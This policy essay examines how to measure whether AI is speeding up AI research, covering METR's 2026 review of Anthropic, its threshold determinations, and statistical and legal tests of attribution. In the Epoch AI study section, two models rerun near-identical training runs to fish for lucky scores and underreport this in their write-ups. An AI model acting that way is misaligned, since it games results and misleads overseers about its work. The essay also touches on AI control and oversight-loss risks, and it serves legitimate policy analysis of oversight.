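A laboratory could reduce interference by randomising whole teams. It would pair teams that work on similar problems, such as filtering training data or designing optimisers, and an outsider would flip a coin to decide which team in each pair may use AI. The teams would keep their code and results to themselves until the trial ends. Each would have a fixed compute budget and its own share of the cluster, so no team could crowd out another. The compute used to run a team's AI agents should count against its budget, or the trial would measure the effect of extra compute as well as the effect of AI.

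After six months, a separate group would add each team's improvements to the same reference method, train models at a fixed scale and measure the gain in algorithmic efficiency. All teams need the same checker because the standard of verification affects the measured gain. One example is the AI company Prime Intellect's work on a contest where agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a set loss. A public leaderboard had accepted the starting method at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's own standard. An agent running GPT-5.5 then cut this to 3,234, a gain of 56 steps, compared with the 40-step difference between the two standards.

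The checkers should also merge all the AI teams' improvements into one training method and all the other teams' improvements into another. Improvements often overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, where a set of changes that should have raised efficiency 21.7-fold raised it only 7.9-fold when combined. Comparing the two merged methods would come closest to measuring the gain that a threshold is meant to limit. But it would produce only one result for each side, so the checkers couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to luck.

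If a randomised trial withheld AI from some teams, those teams would still be using code that AI had already written. The trial would therefore measure the effect of giving up AI now, rather than the effect of never having had it.

### Too few teams

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and still produced a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. A laboratory has far fewer than 246 teams, and measuring each team many times helps only a little, because a lucky or talented team tends to score well every time.

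With three teams in each group, there are 20 ways to choose which three get AI. Even if AI had no effect, there would be a 2 in 20 (10%) chance that every team in one group outperformed every team in the other. Such a trial can therefore never meet the usual 5% standard of evidence, however large AI's effect is. With four teams in each group, there are 70 ways to choose, and the chance of the same result falls to about 3%. But a single strong team in the group without AI would keep the trial from meeting the standard.

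For larger trials, suppose that a team one standard deviation above average finds twice as large an efficiency gain as an average team. This is an assumption, though research success may well be more uneven than that. With n teams in each group, the smallest effect the trial would detect 80% of the time is roughly

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \ \text{doublings of a team's output}$$

The table includes a correction for small samples, which raises the figures slightly.

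| Teams in each group | Smallest effect the trial would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2-fold |
| 8 | 2.8-fold |
| 17 | 2-fold |
| 64 | 1.4-fold |

If a trial with four teams in each group found that AI had doubled output, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 6.6 times the output without AI. A regulator could not tell from this whether AI had reduced output or increased it sixfold.

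Measuring each team's results before the trial would reduce the number of teams needed. If past results predict later ones with a correlation of 0.7, detecting a doubling takes nine teams in each group instead of 17. The trial would still need 18 teams with comparable problems, and a company's most important research may happen in just two or three.

### Cost and refusal

If AI doubles a team's output, a laboratory that bars half its teams from using it for six months loses a quarter of the research it would have done in that time, or about six weeks' work. Few companies in a close race would volunteer for that. They also have little to gain from the result, because measuring a large effect could bring restrictions, and without a measurement they can still dispute how large the effect is.

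Employees also have reasons to refuse a trial. Volunteers in METR's 2025 trial could keep their favourite tasks out of it, but a researcher in a team without AI would lose the tools for all their work, and might see colleagues in the other group make the discoveries that advance careers. Some would ask to move teams or quietly use AI. Cheating was rare in METR's trial, but AI wasn't saving those developers any time, so they had less reason to cheat.

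Randomising access dates is less disruptive. The company gives a new model to some teams at once and to others a few weeks later, in random order, and everyone keeps the previous model in the meantime. Fewer people would object to a short wait than to six months without AI. But a few weeks is hardly long enough for a team to find and validate an efficiency gain, and the trial would again compare one model with another. A longer delay would give better evidence, but more people would object to it.

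With either design, a company could also ask everyone in the trial how much they think AI helps them. If the teams report a fourfold gain and the checkers measure a twofold one, the company could halve the estimates it collects from the rest of its staff. It would have to repeat the comparison as the tools changed, since the error METR found in the estimates of 16 open-source developers in 2025 may be quite different from the error at an AI company today.

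## The first application: Anthropic in 2026

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public position in August 2026 was that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In November, METR, Anthropic and several outside commentators tried to determine whether the company had crossed its gain threshold. The public evidence consisted of benchmark trends, summaries of company records and interviews with staff. It included no randomised trial of research teams, so every estimate of AI's share of the gain depended on judgement.

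### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, it took about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews.

METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, records of AI use, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR mostly analysed figures that the company had supplied.

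METR relies on donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise companies' redactions could affect its future access to those companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

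### How much faster

METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent slope on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period. Anthropic's progress in the last year would therefore have taken roughly two years at the earlier pace.

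Anthropic had calculated almost the same ratio, 1.86, in April, when Mythos Preview alone could have caused most of the change. METR's estimate is about as high and includes another half a year of models, so one lucky score is no longer a good explanation. Some of those models are unreleased. According to Mowshowitz, adding them raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace, though someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

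The 95% interval covers noise in the scores but not the choice of method. When METR varied its analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offers two readings of the gap between 1.4 and 1.9, and they have opposite implications:

- Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. If its models were really gaining 21 points a year before October 2025, instead of 15, then 29 points a year is only 1.4 times as fast, and the figure of 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration.
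- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Tuning can raise a model's scores by more than its real ability, so the other developers' scores would distort the combined trend. The figure of 1.9 would then be the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

The published evidence doesn't show which reading is right. The answer could determine whether the threshold has been met, because Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whether the doubling has to occur in its own models or across the industry, and 1.4 is far from a doubling.

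METR concludes from the index and other evidence that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa describes this as the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. METR says the true figure might be lower, partly because the historical period may have been unusually slow. It also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that the link between these tasks and broader real-world ability is uncertain.

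### How much of it came from AI

METR began the attribution with training compute, and it is confident that faster compute growth did not produce the acceleration. This had been one of the most likely explanations in the spring, when Mythos Preview appeared to be a much larger model than its predecessors. But dprkay notes that METR may mean only that compute doesn't explain the steeper slope, in which case an unusually large training run could still have caused a single jump at Mythos Preview.

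Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration has several possible causes, including new staff, better data, improved reinforcement learning and AI research assistance. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

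Anthropic's researchers also disagreed about the causes. METR quoted 11 of them, by dprkay's count. One ranked hiring first, and another put it in the top two. A researcher identified only as L favoured a factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

The 80% applies only to the current acceleration. METR thinks that other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025, which is plausible because the faster trend began before Anthropic released even Opus 4.5. A new model also takes time to affect the index, since researchers have to learn to use it and the next model has to finish training.

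However, if progress has followed one straight line since October 2025, this account requires a coincidence in which AI's contribution grew about as fast as the other factors faded. That could happen if a company got a temporary boost from adopting a new training technique and its agents improved as the boost wore off. dprkay suggests a simpler history, in which progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. There are too few models to tell whether the line is straight or bends upwards.

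METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life". The 80% therefore mostly reflects AI helping people work faster. Cotra used METR's finding as the starting point for a rough estimate that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast.

### What 80% means for the threshold

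Set the old pace of progress at 1, let m be the current pace, and let s be the share of the increase that would disappear without AI. The pace without AI is then

$$1 + (1 - s)(m - 1)$$

If m is 2 and s is 0.8, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI makes its progress 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also converts METR's two estimates into a factor of about 1.7. Dividing the increase on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8 = 1.74, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

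The table gives the same calculation for METR's central estimate and for the two outer figures that would not surprise it.

| Current pace compared with the old pace | AI's effect if its share is 50% | If 80% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 times | 1.23 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.14 times | 3 times |

Anthropic's policy requires a pace of progress at least double the fastest achieved without significant help from AI, and also double what it would expect now without such help. On METR's central figures, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old trend, so the threshold is 2.4 and a current pace of 2 falls short. A pace of 2 would be enough if AI had caused all of the acceleration, or if "expected without AI" meant a continuation of the old trend. Readers who accept all of METR's numbers could therefore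 still interpret that phrase differently and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic let it share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

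METR could not describe estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks, or forecasts of how future models would score. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful to outsiders because they would show whether training methods have improved as fast as a doubling of overall progress requires. That could confirm or undermine the figure from the index.

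According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't see which bottlenecks it considered or how close they were, so they can't check the rule's condition that further acceleration is likely.

Mowshowitz infers that the index is only the part of the argument METR could publish, and that the unpublished part is stronger. This may be right, since METR put more weight on the redacted evidence. But METR also cautions that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret it. An outsider who saw all the evidence might still settle on a share well below 80%.

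### Four judgements in nine days

Anthropic gave its own verdict in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In the second, on 2 November, it added that this had already happened.

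The November 2 version also contained the first of four judgements that month about the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It was still assessing the data and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Cotra made the second judgement on 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted version. Cotra compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had made the weaker claim that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold.

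In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers, which is the other way to meet the threshold.

One day later, Anthropic amended its prospectus again. It had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models, and it removed the sentence saying it had not designated any of them.

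The last two judgements can both be correct because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's whole research programme, including models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubled pace, so it can meet the threshold before any single model has demonstrably caused the doubling.

Cotra's view can be reconciled with Anthropic's too. Cotra summarizes the policy as comparing the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and a current pace of 2 meets that test. A reader who also requires double what the present pace would be without AI would need to see 2.4. That reader could hold that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold on observed progress, but would once AI raised its pace by another fifth. Anthropic may have reasoned this way, or it may have been unsure whether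 its measurements showed a full doubling.

Nobody outside the company can tell, because Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It's also unclear why "may imminently meet" became "have met" in eight days. METR's assessment was the main new public evidence in that time, but it relied on data that Anthropic already had.

Still, a verdict based on forecasts has an advantage over waiting for proof. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark trend has visibly steepened, the research behind it is finished and the company is already building on the results.

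### What changed afterwards

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop or reduce its AI research assistance. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the first known crossing of a gain threshold became public through an edited paragraph in an investor document.

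The company's policy includes plans for this stage. Anthropic intends to record all critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic would take these precautions while continuing to accelerate, and none of them limits how much faster it may go.

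Anthropic warned investors that, as Claude speeds up its work, the company could lose track of some processes in a way that makes them hard for any group of people to understand and control. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the 2 November filing, adds that Anthropic had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control. Such a rule would restrict how much AI may do alone, which is easier to check than how much capability it has added.

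The threshold also had little visible effect on the pace of releases. Mythos 5.2 came out the same week as the determination. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. At the time, METR was inside Anthropic collecting the data that would show the company was moving about twice as fast as before.

### What sceptics say

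nostalgebraist's objection, that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, is the most serious challenge to the 80%. Anthropic's change of pace is visible on Epoch AI's public index, so it can't be a quirk of the internal one.

METR can answer part of the objection. It accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and it saw internal data on reinforcement learning that outsiders haven't seen. But if the new training technique started the faster trend, the technique could also have sustained it, as apparently happened at OpenAI. To justify 80%, METR needs evidence that this boost has since faded at Anthropic. If METR has such evidence, readers can't examine it.

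dprkay's objections concern the size of the acceleration. Besides the fit that combines a jump at Mythos Preview with a smaller lasting speedup, dprkay drew a line through the Opus models alone. It is steeper than the Mythos line, at nearly 35 points a year, but the two lines would soon meet. dprkay suspects that part of this faster growth is catching up, as Anthropic trains its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones. The differences between these fits may also be noise, because the scores have wide error bars. dprkay nevertheless thinks METR is probably right that the pace is now about double.

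Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks reflect real research at all. Naam compared the task lengths inferred from models' index scores with company data on the work that agents complete. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

A constant gap of this kind wouldn't affect a measure of acceleration, since it would inflate the old pace and the new one equally. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean the index overstates recent progress. The comparison is limited because it covers two other companies, and OpenAI has cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Still, it shows why METR's phrase "well-specified tasks" matters, since Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities and AECI may cover the part of them that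 is improving fastest.

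## Forecasting a jump or detecting it afterwards

A regulator can apply a gain threshold before a developer trains its next model, using a forecast of the gain, or afterwards, using a measurement. The choice depends on how accurate the forecasts are and how long the measurement takes.

### What a developer can predict

Pretraining loss is the easiest quantity to predict. If a company keeps its training method fixed and varies only the compute C, the loss usually follows a smooth curve:

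$$L(C) = c + \frac{a}{C^{b}}$$

Here c is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used, and a and b are constants fitted to small runs. Suppose the part of the loss above c is 0.50 in a run of 10^22 operations and 0.40 in a run of 10^23. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of that part, so the company can expect it to be 0.32 at 10^24 operations and about 0.26 at 10^25. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

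A developer can also test its new method against last year's at small scale, so shortly before a large run it has a fair idea of how much effective compute the new model will add. The next model is much easier to forecast than the pace of progress next year, because most of the research behind that model is finished by then.

Specific abilities are harder to predict, because loss is an average over every kind of text. Even a good forecast of a model's index score leaves its benchmark results uncertain. If the forecast equals ARC-AGI's difficulty but could be 2 index points too high or too low, the expected score on that benchmark could be anything from 40% to 60%. Scores near zero are even less informative. The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, and nobody could have predicted from those scores that a model would reach 99.95% in September.

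The effects of new ideas are the hardest to forecast, because a scaling curve assumes that the method stays the same. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated at about the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Extending the earlier trend in its index would have predicted roughly half the pace that followed. AI research assistance is supposed to produce new ideas faster, so forecasts are least reliable for the gains that a threshold is meant to catch.

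### Research tasks as warning signs

A regulator could instead test whether existing models can do AI research, and treat success as a warning. Epoch AI tried a demanding version of this test in October 2026, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published and which has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

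GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. In its notes, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

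Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully match it. This suggests that coming up with an idea and carrying it out were both bottlenecks. The test also goes out of date quickly, because each new model has to be tested on a discovery too recent to be in its training data.

Another study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks can mislead here because they mostly contain narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

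These seemingly reassuring results would have given poor warning of a speed-up in AI research. The month Epoch AI published its study, METR was finishing the assessment that found Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Models that can't invent a training method can still help researchers by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol itself post-trained a smaller model autonomously from a fairly vague prompt. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's risk analysis for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

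Easier tests have the opposite fault, because models pass them long before the pace of progress changes much. A useful warning test would need tasks of intermediate difficulty, and nobody yet knows which tasks those are.

### The record of forecasts

The 20% and 8% forecasts mentioned at the start come from METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The 20% figure is the median forecast of only 8 AI forecasting experts, and the 8% figure is the median of only 10 generalist "superforecasters". Both groups estimated the probability that effective compute would grow three times as fast in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 to 2024.

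The participants also said how test results would change their forecasts. If AI outdid human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, but the experts' would barely change, to 20.5%. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people on day-long research tasks, since many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. These medians are fragile because there were so few participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

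The deadline is still two years away, and a doubling at one company falls short of a tripling. But the forecasters' baseline was an earlier, slower period than METR's. Epoch AI's index rose 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before, and METR found a further 1.4-fold acceleration when it included every developer. Multiplied together, these give about 2.6 times the earlier pace. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different indices and neither measures effective compute directly, but it makes a tripling look much more likely than 8%.

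Forecasts for 2026 were too low. METR's central figures imply a factor of about 1.7, well above Ryan Greenblatt's range of 1.15 to 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Lifland and colleagues call this level "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given even odds that, before 2029, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

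Greenblatt had been wrong in the other direction a year earlier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, which meant models might have had an eight-hour time horizon by August. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

Anthropic came closer in 2026. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, it estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz points out. Anthropic was estimating the current speedup, which is easier than forecasting one, but its estimate suggests that a regulator relying on outside forecasters would have been surprised when the company was not.

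### How long detection takes

Measuring progress afterwards avoids these errors but takes time, because a regulator needs several models to estimate a slope. If each model's score contains random noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted slope is

$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

where the t's are the release dates in years and t̄ is their average. For n models released at equal intervals of Δ years, this becomes

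$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

Suppose a developer's baseline is known to be exactly 15 index points a year and its true pace has just doubled to 30. The developer releases a model every two months, and the noise is 2 points per model. The regulator can say with 95% confidence that the slope has changed if the estimated slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from 15.

| Releases since the change | Months from first to last | 95% margin, points a year | Chance of detecting the change | Progress made, in months at the old pace |
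|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | ±16.6 | 42% | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | ±10.5 | 80% | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | ±7.4 | 98% | 16 |
| 7 | 12 | ±4.4 | Over 99% | 24 |

The old and new slopes differ by 15 points a year. With three releases, the margin of error is wider than that, so even an estimate of exactly 30 points a year would not be enough to show that progress had sped up. With four releases, the margin is narrower than the difference, but by then the developer has made as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year.

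Even this shows only that progress is faster than 15 points a year. If the estimate after four releases is 30, the interval runs from 19.5 to 40.5, or 1.3 to 2.7 times the baseline. A developer whose pace had exactly doubled could dispute the finding indefinitely, because more data would narrow the interval around 2 without moving all of it above 2. If the pace had tripled to 45, the regulator could show after four releases that it exceeded 30. By then, the developer would have made as much progress as it used to make in 18 months.

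Testing internal models every month would shorten the wait from six months to four, if the errors in successive scores were independent. A regulator that knew the level of the old trend as well as its slope could act sooner still. A model released four months after the change should score 5 points above the old line, or 2.5 times the noise. But a one-time jump of 5 points would look the same, which was the difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview.

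Real measurements take longer than the example suggests. In the example, a year of data gives an interval of 1.7 to 2.3 times the baseline, whereas METR's interval for Anthropic after about a year was 1.5 to 2.8. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR suspected from six data points in its first report on time horizons that progress had sped up in 2024, and confirmed it in its 2026 update. Even with unusual access to internal data, METR took until 5 November, almost four months, to publish its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 might already have crossed the threshold.

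### What a ban can still do

Once the regulator has its evidence, it can forbid the developer to release the model, use it for research or train a successor, but it can't take back the gain. The staff know the methods that produced the model, so even if the developer deleted the weights, it could train an equivalent model for less money than the first attempt. The developer may also have used the model during the months of waiting to find further improvements.

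Theft further weakens a late ban. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that if AI can improve itself with little human help, a leaked system can keep improving. A thief would not need a team of skilled researchers, and a ban on the original developer would not affect the stolen copy.

They also describe "adaptation lag", in which safety tests and government oversight fall behind the models. When they wrote, government institutes assessed models only before outside release and could not track models used inside a company. They estimate that most of the necessary safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a developer that starts preparing when a regulator detects the jump is far too late. Clymer and colleagues treat their own thresholds as deadlines for having safeguards ready, which makes the exact date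 of crossing less important.

### Acting at twofold to avoid threefold

Another remedy for late detection is to set the limit below the point of danger. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson proposes that developers pause when software progress reaches twice its 2020–2023 pace, rather than three times. Software progress here means gains from better methods without more compute. If the compute needed for a given ability used to halve every year, at three times that pace it would halve every four months, an eightfold gain in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from AI that is already extremely capable.

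Developers could continue past a twofold speedup if they already had strong protections, such as security against theft by states and outside approval of major decisions. To avoid reacting to a fluke, Davidson would wait for three years' worth of progress in 18 months if AI is plausibly the cause. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, he would accept one year's worth in six months.

The margin works only if the pace rises slowly enough. If the progress multiplier doubles every year, it goes from 2 to 3 in about seven months, so a test that needs six months of data leaves about a month to act. If the multiplier doubles every six months, the developer passes 3 before the test can confirm that the multiplier reached 2. The 18-month version of the test would be too late in both cases.

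Davidson recognises that this warning sign would fail if the acceleration were sudden, and adds a second one, a set of perhaps ten research tasks. The tasks only have to be easy enough that any model able to triple the pace would pass, and they don't have to measure the speedup itself. Many harmless models would also pass, so a developer that doubted the result could give the model to a few employees and measure its effect on their work. If the developer then decided to proceed, it could review that decision every month for six months.

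### False alarms and misses

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely than the 95% standard suggests. Each test has a 2.5% chance of making ordinary progress look too fast. With a test at each of 18 releases over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in three. A regulator could reduce that chance to 5% by tightening the standard, but in the example above it would then have only an even chance of detecting a doubling after four releases. After five releases (eight months), the chance would be 88%.

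A false alarm costs the developer research time and perhaps its lead, and if a less careful rival overtakes it, the public loses too. A few false alarms would also make the next real one easier to ignore. A miss gives up the time in which people could have prepared. If F is the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a miss and p the probability that the acceleration is real, pausing is worthwhile when

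$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a regulator should act at a probability of only 10%. Demanding 95% confidence treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, which hardly anyone who wants a gain threshold believes. Lower standards such as "plausibly due to AI" make more sense, provided that the first response is easy to reverse. Davidson's proposed response would be, since developers would pause at least temporarily while they investigated the cause.

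### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic's policy combines the two approaches by counting a doubling that the company observes or expects. This is a sensible compromise because a credible forecast can trigger the rule without six months of scores, and a measurement can still trigger it when forecasters have been too cautious, as most were in 2026.

The word "expect" is the weak point, because Anthropic gives no probability, time horizon or method for it. If the multiplier is 1.4 and rising, a company could say that it has crossed the threshold because it expects a doubling eventually, or that it hasn't because it doesn't expect one this quarter. The clause gave the public no advance notice the first time it was used, because Anthropic announced its forecast-based determination five days after METR published its measurement.

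A tighter version would have the developer state, before each large training run, the probability that its pace over the next six months will be at least double the baseline. The rule would set the probability that triggers it, say 25%, and an outsider would compare past forecasts with what happened. Anthropic already makes forecasts of this general kind, since it has shown predicted metrics for a future model to METR. A forecast that reaches the trigger could lead to stronger security, outside review and a temporary cap on research agents, with a full stop reserved for a measured doubling. The forecaster would still have to estimate how much of the coming gain AI would cause.

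## What legal tests of causation would say

Courts have long had to decide whether to attribute a result to one cause when several were at work, and how certain they must be to do so. Their tests could supply the wording for the attribution part of a gain threshold. The leading cases concern fires, drugs and asbestos, so applying their tests to AI research is only an analogy.

Suppose that in March an AI agent finds a better way to filter training data, and this adds 3 points to a company's score on a capability index. The company's human researchers would have found the same improvement in June.

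### The but-for test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in Britain and the United States divide causation into two parts. Cause in fact concerns whether an act made a difference to the result. Proximate cause concerns whether the link is close enough for the law to hold someone responsible. Under the but-for test, the usual test for cause in fact, an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The general form of a gain threshold is a numerical but-for test, because it subtracts the gain without AI from the gain with it.

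In the example, whether AI caused the improvement depends on how one describes the result. Without the agent, the company would not have had the improvement in March, so AI caused the company to have it then. But the company would have had it by December anyway, so AI did not cause the company to have it by the end of the year.

Criminal courts face this problem in every homicide, because the victim would have died eventually. They resolve it by requiring that a cause make its effect happen sooner. In *Oxendine v. State*, a Delaware case from 1987, a father had beaten a son who already had a fatal injury, and the prosecution could not prove that the beating hastened the boy's death. The court therefore overturned the father's manslaughter conviction, but he was still punished for assault. By this standard, the agent caused the gain, because it brought the improvement forward by three months.

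Applying a gain threshold requires knowing how much of a gain AI caused, as well as whether it caused any. An inspector who compared the company in May with the same company without AI would attribute 3 points to the agent, but an inspector who did the same in September would attribute none. AI only made the gain arrive earlier, so a rule has to specify whether earlier arrival counts. The 3 points count if the rule limits the pace of progress, which is closer to the purpose of a gain threshold, but not if it limits how capable models may eventually become with AI's help.

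Even then, bringing discoveries forward is not the same as speeding up progress for good. Suppose AI brings every discovery forward by three months. The company is then always three months ahead of where it would have been, but it moves at the old pace. If progress without AI would be steady,

$$\text{progress multiplier} = 1 + \frac{\text{growth in the lead}}{\text{time elapsed}}$$

In the year the lead grows from zero to three months, the company makes 15 months of progress in 12, a multiplier of 1.25. If the lead stays at three months the next year, the multiplier falls back to 1, although AI is still a but-for cause of every improvement arriving when it does. To keep progressing at twice the normal pace, the company has to extend the lead by 12 months every year. After two years, AI would have to be finding improvements that people working without it would not have found for another two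 years.

The three months are also a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a sailor who drowns after someone has destroyed the ship's life preserver. It is hard to know whether anybody would have thrown it in time and far enough. It is also hard to know whether the AI company's researchers would have thought of the new filter, found the chips to test it and persuaded their managers to use it. The company has an obvious motive to say that its researchers were only days away from doing so.

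### Two sufficient causes

If the agent and a human team find the improvement independently on the same day, the company would have it even if only one of them had found it, so by the but-for test neither caused the gain. The same problem arises when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and courts do not let both fire-starters escape liability in such cases.

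The best-known repair is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from an idea in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law* (1959). Each fire, together with dry timber and enough air, forms a set of conditions sufficient to destroy the house. Each fire is a necessary part of its own set, so both are causes. By the same reasoning, the agent and the human team both caused the gain.

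In the original example, only the agent gets credit under the NESS test. The agent's search, together with the company's data and chips, was sufficient for the improvement to exist in March. The human search was not part of any set of conditions that was sufficient by then. The agent's search is like a fire that burns down a house before a second fire arrives.

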